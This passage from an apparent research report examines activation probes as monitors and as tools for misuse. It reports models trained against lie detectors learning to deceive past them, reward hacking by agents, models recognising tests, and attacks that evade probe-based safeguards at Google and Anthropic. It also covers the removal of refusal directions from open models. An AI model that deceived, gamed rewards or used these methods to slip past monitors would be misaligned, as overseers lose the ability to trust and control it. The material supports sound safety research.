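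With DPO, by contrast, fewer than 25 per cent of the model's answers were lies at realistic detector accuracies. DPO trained the model on fixed pairs of answers, so it couldn't try out lies and see which ones succeeded. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also reduced lying. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, strengthening the penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero, while a very weak penalty left it at about 90 per cent.

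Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for drift, and monitors that aren't used in training. They don't know whether this would work for much more capable models. Such models might learn to exploit a detector from fewer of its mistakes, and some developers now use much weaker drift penalties when they train reasoning models.

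*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a similar pattern in work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who used deception probes to penalise models during reinforcement learning. Their results also depended on the detector, the training method and the penalty for drift. Other studies report that optimisation can defeat probes on a model's activations. Wehner and Fritz cite examples by Gupta and Jenner and by Bailey and colleagues.

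### Reading from a copy that doesn't change

A probe may be called "frozen" because its own weights are fixed, or because the model it reads is fixed too. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, only the probe's weights were fixed, and it read the activations of the model in training. That model could improve its probe score by changing its activations while writing the same text. A developer can prevent this by giving the text to a frozen copy of the original model and running the probe on the copy. The model in training can then change its score only by changing what it writes.

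*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and other probes, reading the frozen copy, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning was this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

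The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the claims that the model fixed or withdrew. Gemma without the probe-based training, but with the same monitor and inserted corrections, produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations. Much of the full system's reduction therefore comes from monitoring rather than from training on probe scores.

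Still, the training helped somewhat, and the researchers found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, judged the final answers separately. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier for the model than learning to evade the probes, but they accept that more training might change this.

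The setup of the hallucination experiment resembles the design that Byrnes defends. He thinks the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain uses something like a readout of beliefs as a reward signal. On his account, that signal changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs it reads, so it doesn't directly corrupt itself. He proposes studying AI systems with the same separation. The frozen copy in the experiment played a similar role to the beliefs because training couldn't alter it.

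Byrnes admits that such a system could still stumble on a form of deception that the readout misses, be rewarded for it and do it more often. Cundy and Gleave's results show that this can happen. Their detector also read the original model, so the trained model could influence it only by changing its text, but that was enough to evade the detector when it missed many lies. Reading a frozen copy prevents a model from satisfying the probe by changing its internals instead of its behavior, but it doesn't correct the probe's mistakes.

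### From a reading tool to a writing tool

In all of these experiments, training against a probe changed how a model behaves, even though the probe only read activations and its direction was never added to them, as it would be in steering. The change also lasts longer than steering, because it is in the model's weights and remains after the developer removes the probe.

Training a model against its own probe makes reading harder to distinguish from steering, even when the probe would make a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that some truthfulness probes had only about a fifth of the mean difference's steering effect. Training only needs a score that separates better answers from worse ones, so the probe's direction doesn't have to control anything. Non-linear probes also worked, although they have no single direction to add.

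In principle, someone could instead reward a model for scoring high on a probe for harmfulness or deception. None of these experiments tested this, so how well it would work is unknown. For harmful compliance, the probe would add little, since ordinary fine-tuning already undoes an open model's safety training. For toxicity, a text classifier is at least as good a training signal as a probe.

A probe is most useful when the property is expensive to judge from text. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with their probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search. A developer could use this cheaper scoring to make a model more accurate. A published probe for a property that is equally hard to judge, such as whether a model believes what it says, would offer the same savings to someone who wanted to train a model to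 have less of that property.

### Does refitting give the defender an advantage?

The results with updated probes suggest a reply to the gradient objection, which is that if an optimiser defeats one probe, the defender can train another as long as the information is still in the activations. New probes recovered the signal in almost every case above, including after training had defeated a frozen probe.

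The developer has an advantage in these experiments because they have the labelled examples and the current weights, and they decide when to update the probe. The model never gets many steps to exploit an old one. A developer who publishes a probe loses part of this advantage, because anyone with the open model can optimise against the fixed version for as long as they like. The developer doesn't see those attempts and can't refit the probe between them.

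Refitting also solves a different problem from the one a deployed monitor faces. Training changes the model's weights, so the same labelled answers produce new activations and a new probe. In a deployed model, the weights stay the same while attackers change their prompts, so refitting on the old examples gives much the same probe. To improve the probe, the defender needs examples of the prompts that got through, which usually means noticing some of them first.

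A developer could instead publish one probe and secretly run another, trained on different examples. Wehner and Fritz found some support for this, since two probes they kept out of training still had an average AUROC of 0.94 after DPO with a single other probe. But they weren't trying to defeat those two probes. Someone with an open model can also train many probes of their own and optimise against all of them, so keeping a probe secret helps more when the model is closed.

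## Probes guarding deployed systems

Google and Anthropic run probes on commercial models whose weights they keep private, so customers can only query the models. In this setting, probes use almost no extra compute, catch many attacks about as reliably as a full language model, and work best alongside one. They miss far more attacks when someone disguises the request, and the published tests don't include an attacker who has the model's weights.

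### Reusing the model's own computation

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could screen the prompts instead, but one as capable as Gemini might double the cost of each answer.

A probe needs less compute than a language model classifier because Gemini has to compute activations for every token of the prompt anyway. The probe reads the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, scores each token, combines these scores into one for the prompt and compares it with a threshold. These steps are the only extra work, and they take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model as the classifier.

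Cyberattacks are hard for any monitor to detect because harmful requests resemble useful ones, such as a student asking how a famous data breach worked or a programmer asking for a list of weaknesses in some code. Ordinary prompts also vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many innocent users. The researchers therefore chose each probe's threshold with a measure that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

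### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, every other token scores −0.5, and the probe flags any average above zero. The average is 0.55 in a 1,000-token prompt, so the probe flags it, but about −0.5 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the same request.

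In the researchers' tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10 per cent of short attacks and 88 per cent of long ones. It still gives every token some weight, and over hundreds of thousands of tokens these small weights add up.

Taking the highest token score instead of an average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. One probe that did so missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts. The more tokens a prompt has, the more likely one of them is to score high by chance.

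The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. This lets a short attack stand out in a long prompt, but usually keeps a single odd token from doing so. The probe missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar overall result but cost 22 times as much.

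### What the selected probe missed

The table compares the selected probe with the simple average and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The jailbreaks are publicly known ways of wording a prompt to get round a model's safeguards. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to break it. For the adaptive set, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each harmful request.

| Test prompts | Linear probe, simple average (%) | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
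|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Adaptive red-teaming prompts missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
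| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, and the probe did better on long attacks and known jailbreaks. But the probe missed twice as many adaptive prompts as Gemini did. Its low miss rate on known jailbreaks, which were also absent from its training data, did not predict this.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each adaptive prompt in a single attempt, and an automatic check confirmed that the answer was still harmful. The team had first tried a more elaborate method, in which the attacking model received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded and tried again, but it was not significantly better. Neither method needs the probe's weights or gradient. The probe therefore misses roughly 42 per cent of adaptive prompts when the attacker knows nothing about its internals, and an attacker who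 can compute the gradient should be able to do at least as well.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that a significant reduction is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to achieve. Some of Kramár and colleagues' other probes missed far fewer of the adaptive prompts, but the one with the lowest miss rate, 4 per cent, also flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts.

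The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance the team thought possible. The team then used the same system to improve the instructions that generate adaptive attacks. This kind of automated search can help both attackers and defenders. It doesn't require a gradient, but it does require a way to score each attempt. Google could score its own attempts as often as it liked, while an outsider learns only whether the service answered.

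### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade lets a monitor that uses little compute handle the easy cases and pass the rest to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts that score in between.

When the probe passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. It could also match Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But passing on more prompts beyond a certain point made the estimated results worse, which suggests that the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong.

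Having a language model check the prompts a monitor flags matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks. A monitor that catches 91 of them and wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of the rest will raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 80 is correct. Blocking every flagged user would be unacceptable, but checking about 7,000 prompts out of a million takes little compute.

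Google drew on these findings when it decided to deploy probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The tests covered only prompts, not the model's answers, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the deployed probes.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The older version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. Attackers got past it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt.

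The new system monitors the answer while Claude writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. This creates a problem in training, because the labels cover whole conversations. Two conversations might share the same harmless opening, with only one later becoming harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful.

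Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position in the text in proportion to

exp(z/τ),

where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens and τ is a constant, here set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful conversation, the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless conversation, any confident alarm gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily.

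The resulting probe is linear and reads all of the model's layers at once. It let through about 1.4 per cent of about 7,000 attempts by human red-teamers to extract information about weapons. This rate nearly matched that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the researchers' example, a probe of this sort needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small language model needs about 8 billion.

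In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running the new system alongside the existing one. The new system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But two intermediate versions without probes had refused slightly less, just under 0.04 per cent, so the probe's main contribution was to reduce costs.

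The production system uses about a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that reads every conversation. Anthropic had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with a cascade of two language models, newer models and better engineering, and the probe cut it by a further factor of 8. In the earlier cascade, a model a third the size of the Haiku classifier read everything and passed a tenth of the traffic on to it. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With the probe in front, which adds almost no compute, the Haiku classifier reads only 5.5 per cent of traffic, which takes 0.055.

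Anthropic extended the approach to cyberattacks when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was using probes to flag potential misuse in real time and could block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic developed six new probes for this purpose, according to Cyber Security News.

Probes also need maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor is fitted to one version of a model, but companies often change their models by training them further or storing the weights less precisely. Most studies test a probe only on the version it was built for. A company that keeps its labelled examples can refit the probe after each update. An outsider with an old copy of the probe couldn't be sure that it still matched the model.

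### Red-teaming without the weights

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could break the production system by finding one strategy that made Claude answer eight questions about weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, no strategy got Claude to answer all eight in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One strategy did get answers to more than five of the questions at that level, after 30 hours of work. The researchers call this a high-risk vulnerability but not a universal jailbreak. But at the start of their paper they define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on most of the target questions, and this one would qualify. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the stricter definition.

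The researchers compare their systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. The production system had the lowest rate, 0.005, against 0.009 for the earlier cascade and 0.019 for the older pair of classifiers. But these rates come from only 1, 5 and 13 vulnerabilities, respectively. If the production system had been no stronger than the earlier cascade, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with about a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. If it had been no stronger than the older pair, that chance would have been about 12 per cent. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The bounty rules and half of the questions also changed between the campaigns.

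More skilled attackers may do better than the bounty hunters. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, but the researchers report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The researchers report no comparable expert result for the production system.

An attacker who has to disguise everything to get past a monitor may also get poor answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the type that had defeated the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that people could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

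The bounty hunters had only query access. The defence they faced was both secret and layered, so the results don't show how much secrecy and layering each contributed. If red-teamers with the weights of the model, the probe and the classifier had also failed, that would be evidence that layering works without secrecy. The bounty programme didn't test this, so its results are weak evidence of how well a published probe would protect an open model.

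### Why independent errors help

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two language-model classifiers did, even though the probe used much less compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain this by noting that the probe's ranking of the red-teaming conversations differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' rankings differed from each other.

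Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they always miss the same ones, together they still miss 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both only 1 per cent of the time.

The probe and the classifier were trained on the same sort of data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. The classifier reads the text, while the probe reads the results of Claude's processing of it. Kramár and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Youstra and colleagues, that probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. A model that can follow such a request has already deciphered it, and a probe can use the result. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters left open whether probes would benefit in this way in practice.

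This matters to the gradient objection because a gradient shows an attacker how to lower one particular monitor's score. Doing so will tend to lower a second monitor's score as well if both rely on the same features, but the second monitor may still detect the attack if it relies on different ones.

Suppose a harmful conversation scores 3 on both the probe and the classifier, and the system blocks any final score above zero. If the probe worked alone, an attacker would need to lower its score to zero. Under the production formula, if the classifier's score stays at 3, the attacker must lower the probe's score to about −2.5 to bring the final score to zero.

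The cascade removes some of this benefit, because the classifier reads only what the probe passes on. If the probe passed on every conversation scoring above −1, the attacker in this example would need to lower the score only to −1 to avoid the classifier. Anthropic reduces the risk by setting the threshold low. The probe passes on about 110 times as many conversations as the system refuses, so a harmful one has to score quite low to escape a second check. The probe is still the part of the system an attacker would most want to study.

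The errors of a text classifier and a probe may also become less independent when an attacker can optimise against both. Cunningham and colleagues measured the errors on attacks by people who could not optimise against either monitor. Someone with access to both monitors' gradients could search for a prompt that lowers both scores. Combining the two therefore helps most when the attacker knows the internals of only one or neither.

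### Watching the model's own conduct

Companies also use probes to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models, with activation probes as the first layer. A language model reviews what the probes flag, and automated investigators examine the serious cases.

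OpenAI tunes its probes to flag too much rather than too little, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). It also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. This partly closes the gap in a cascade, where activity with a low probe score would otherwise go unreviewed. If OpenAI sampled each item independently, misconduct spread over 45 unflagged items would have a 90 per cent chance of being reviewed at least once, compared with 5 per cent for a single item.

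According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company uses the random sample because it is still assessing whether its probes can detect kinds of misalignment it doesn't yet know about. Training runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect more monitoring of this kind. Until recently, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks fully in the long term. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, including monitoring activations.

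A model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can plan something without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text can't detect the plan until the model acts. This makes tools that read internals more valuable, whether or not they are dual-use.

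Anthropic has found cases in which a model's activations revealed something that its text did not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 this way before its release, the descriptions in some cases indicated that Claude had recognised a test without mentioning it, and independent methods supported this. A developer needs to know this, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The same method could in principle be used for writing as well as reading. Someone with write access could describe a state, use the second language model to turn the description into an activation, and put that activation into the model.

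Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task by a shortcut that the developer didn't intend, such as copying the answer key. The researchers tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the test. These figures cover a wide range of behaviour, from reasoning about hidden tests to reciting a memorised solution when the instructions asked for an original one.

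The researchers took a mean difference over simple, artificial coding examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check its meaning, they looked for the internet texts that scored highest along it. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat. This suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, not just a quirk of the coding examples.

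Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. The company sells such monitors, so independent tests would make these claims more convincing. Still, there is a clear need for cheap monitoring. Goodfire points out that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read.

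The conversion objection applies directly to Goodfire's direction, because the direction is already a mean difference and all three models are open. This doesn't establish whether adding or removing the direction would change how much a model cheats.

When a company monitors its own model, the gradient is dangerous mainly if the company trains the model against the probe. Goodfire suggests other uses for the score, such as pausing a run when a probe detects cheating and fixing the tasks that encourage it.

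## What has been published, and how its authors judged the risk

After researchers published the refusal direction in 2024, people used it to remove refusals from thousands of open models. Misuse of a published probe would leave far fewer traces, so counting cases can't show whether reading or steering is more dangerous. A team deciding what to publish can instead ask how each part of its work would help someone who already has the model.

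### What followed the refusal direction

People share open models on a website called Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts those whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. The researchers searched the site for 55 keywords and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results as relevant. These included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, all dating from January 2024 to early March 2026.

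The count is rough, because nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand. It also covers every method of removing safety training, and 21 per cent of the original models have no indication of which method their makers used. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made by removing the refusal direction, up from about 600 in 2024. By May 2026, these models outnumbered those modified in other ways.

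*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that the 20 modified models it tested complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models.

The 2024 paper didn't cause all of this. People were already removing safety training by training models further. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), new uploads of such models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, so the growth began more than a year before the paper appeared.

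For this reason, Arditi and colleagues argued in both their earlier post and their ethics statement that their method didn't substantially change the risk of releasing open models. They acknowledged it "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safety training. They also thought a scientific consensus on the limits of current safeguards would help future policy.

Their method was much cheaper than further training, though. It could modify a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5, while *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that spent just under $200 on further training for a model of that size. It also needed no examples of harmful answers. The difference in price would hardly matter to a determined attacker but might matter to a hobbyist, and 10a Labs found that 61 per cent of the people and groups making these models had published only one. The ethics statement is therefore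 more convincing about the risk from one determined attacker than about how many people would make such models.

The largest jump in the supply of modified models came about 17 months after the paper, when a developer released a program that automates the removal. Before then, removal required some knowledge of a model's internals. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 original modified models per month before the program's release and about 338 per month afterwards. The program depended on the research, but it seems to have increased the supply more than the paper did.

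The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend a modified model. The number of new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025, when modified models became easier to install and before the automated program existed. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for fraud and malware but also content that merely exploits the lack of safeguards.

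There is less evidence about what people do with the models, because they run on private computers. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The outlet also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research.

Publication can't easily be undone. Each original model has 2.4 compressed copies on average, often under other people's accounts. When one large account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models remained elsewhere.

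### Why misused probes are harder to count

These studies don't show whether anyone has misused a published probe, because the researchers were looking for modified models. Even a thorough search that found no cases would be weak evidence that published probes are safe.

People who modify a model often upload it under a name that advertises the change. Someone who uses a published probe to disguise a prompt has no reason to announce it, and the company running the monitor may never notice. If each such case had a 1 per cent chance of being detected, investigators would still have a 37 per cent chance of detecting none out of 100. Finding nothing would then be less than three times as likely with no misuse as with 100 cases.

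Attackers have also had few opportunities. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run their probes on private models, so a lack of recorded attacks on those probes would be weak evidence about the risk to a service that runs a published probe on an open model.

The existing counts could already include misuse of published probes. If someone turned a probe into a steering vector and removed that direction from a model, the result would look like any other modified model.

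The refusal direction shows how hard it is to separate tools for reading a model from tools for steering it. People have used the direction to modify thousands of models. Arditi and colleagues also used it as a readout, which helped them understand an attack that adds a string of text to make a model answer harmful requests. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests normally scored high along the direction, but adding one such string lowered the score nearly to that of harmless requests.

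### What a team can release separately

A paper about a probe may come with several things that its authors could release separately. The table shows what each gives someone who already has white-box access to the model.

| Component | Under the conversion objection | Under the gradient objection |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that a probe can read a concept at a certain layer | Shows where to look, but supplies no vector | Shows what a monitor could detect, but supplies no gradient |
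| Labelled examples | Supply the mean difference, which usually steers better than the probe | Let others train a similar probe and use its gradient |
| The probe's weights | May steer as they are, and can be converted with unlabelled text | Supply the probe's exact gradient |
| The threshold | Adds nothing | Shows how far the score must fall, but adds no gradient |
| Training code | Saves work, but supplies no vector without examples | Saves work and makes a substitute probe more like the original |

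If a probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its training examples and settings are public, withholding its weights achieves nothing. Such a probe has exactly one best set of weights for those examples and settings, so anyone can reproduce it, apart from rounding errors.

Withholding the threshold loses the least, because researchers can still report how missed cases trade off against false alarms at every threshold, and that is enough for others to judge the probe. A company that runs the probe can keep its threshold private.

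The hardest decision is whether to publish the labelled examples, because they are the most useful part for both defenders and attackers. The published probe weights work on only one version of one model, but the examples let a defender refit the probe, or an attacker compute the mean difference, for any open model.

The table may understate the importance of code. Modified models spread faster once software made them easy to produce, and the same could happen with conversion. Barez and colleagues describe how an automated agent could use a probe to construct a steering vector, choose the layers to apply it to and test whether the model uses that direction, without human involvement. Their example agent looks for hidden gender bias, but none of these steps is specific to bias.

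### Building a probe from a few examples

Withholding a probe and its data is effective only if other people can't collect enough examples of their own. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well probes work when positive examples are scarce. They had in mind defenders, who may one day have thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a few of it misbehaving.

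They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or far more. One task was to detect spam emails with Google's Gemma-2-9B, using up to 1,750 negative examples. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, using up to 340. Adding the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, but the gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

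A short calculation with the mean difference suggests why. If activations within each class have a variance of σ² along some direction, then the mean difference estimated from n positive and m negative examples has a variance of

σ² (1/n + 1/m)

along that direction. With 10 examples of each kind, the sum in brackets is 0.2. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.1, the same as with 20 of each. Ordinary negative examples, which are easy to collect, can thus make up for some of the missing positives.

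Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style.

These results don't show that a few examples are always enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and that complex misalignment may be much harder to detect. The gains are averages for the five best of 13 probe designs, and someone with only three positive examples would struggle to identify those five. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

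A substitute probe can also detect a concept well without pointing in the same direction as the original. Suppose activations vary in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and the concept shifts the average by 3. The best probe points along the true mean difference and has an AUROC of about 0.98. A mean difference estimated from 10 positives and 1,750 negatives would typically have an AUROC of about 0.93, but its cosine similarity with the best probe would be about 0.69, an angle of 47 degrees.

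In this example, an attacker who steered with the substitute would get about 69 per cent of the true mean difference's effect at the same strength, assuming only the part along the true direction matters. An attacker who optimised against the substitute would need a change about 1.5 times as large to lower the withheld probe's score by the same amount. With 100 positive examples, this falls to about 1.06 times. Withholding the probe would therefore make the attacker's work somewhat harder, but less so as the attacker finds more examples.

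Withholding therefore protects very little when a probe detects refusal, because examples of refusal are easy to find, and more when it detects deliberate deception, because those examples are scarce. A laboratory that wants to withhold something would do better to withhold its few confirmed cases of deception than the probe's weights. But other laboratories would need the same cases to build their own monitors, so sharing them privately may be better than publishing them or keeping them secret.

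### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are a hard case because training the reading tool also produces a writing tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together, the reading tool to describe an activation and the writing tool to rebuild the activation from that description. They used reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

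The writing half is there to test the reading half. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A developer using this method has to train the writer along with the reader, but could publish only the reader.

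Anthropic released its code and, with Neuronpedia, a site where anyone can explore autoencoders for several open models. A commenter on *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a forum thread about the release, lists trained versions for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The commenter describes them as turning activations into text and doesn't mention the half that turns text back into activations. But someone with the code and an open model could train that half, given enough computing power.

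The conversion objection is in one way stronger for this tool than for a probe. A probe's weights can only help someone change the concept it was trained on, while the tool's writing half accepts any description, so it could help someone produce a state they have no examples of. This adds little for refusal, since examples are plentiful. It might matter more for states whose examples an attacker couldn't easily find, such as a model's belief that nobody is watching it, because the tool might replace those examples.

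It isn't clear how well this would work. Training rewards the writing half for producing an activation that resembles the original, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour in the described way. Small errors in the rebuilt activation could greatly affect what later layers compute. An accurate reconstruction also contains whatever else was in the original activation, so inserting it may change more than the intended concept.

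Even if the writing half were withheld, the reading half would still assign probabilities to text, so someone could in principle use its gradient to find changes to the activation that make a chosen description more likely, as Pan, Chen and Steinhardt did with their decoder. They could also use this method to hide a state from anyone reading the descriptions.

Defenders also benefit more than they would from a probe, because they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic gives the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a problem few developers would have thought to label examples for beforehand. The descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused it.

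Anthropic's release probably gave attackers little, because the models are open and anyone who has them can already compute steering vectors for most concepts.

### What researchers say about publishing

Barez and colleagues call interpretability inherently dual-use but oppose restricting research on it. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets other people check results, repeat experiments and find hidden failures. They think people should respond to the dual-use problem by testing and deploying these tools carefully.

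They still advise researchers to weigh the harm that a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour could do, and to withhold it when that is warranted. They also say that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before publishing the details. A field can be open without publishing everything, but each researcher still has to decide which details to keep private.

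Fixing the problem before publication works best for closed models, because the company can change the model or its monitors for every user at once. It would have done little about the refusal direction, because although developers could have made their next models more resistant, they couldn't have changed the copies of the 13 open models that people had already downloaded.

The developer of the program that automatically removes models' refusals defends its release on different grounds, arguing that access is worth the risk rather than that the risk is small. He told Michigan Public that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objects to a few companies deciding what a model may answer, and he is working to keep his program available even if hosting sites take down modified models.

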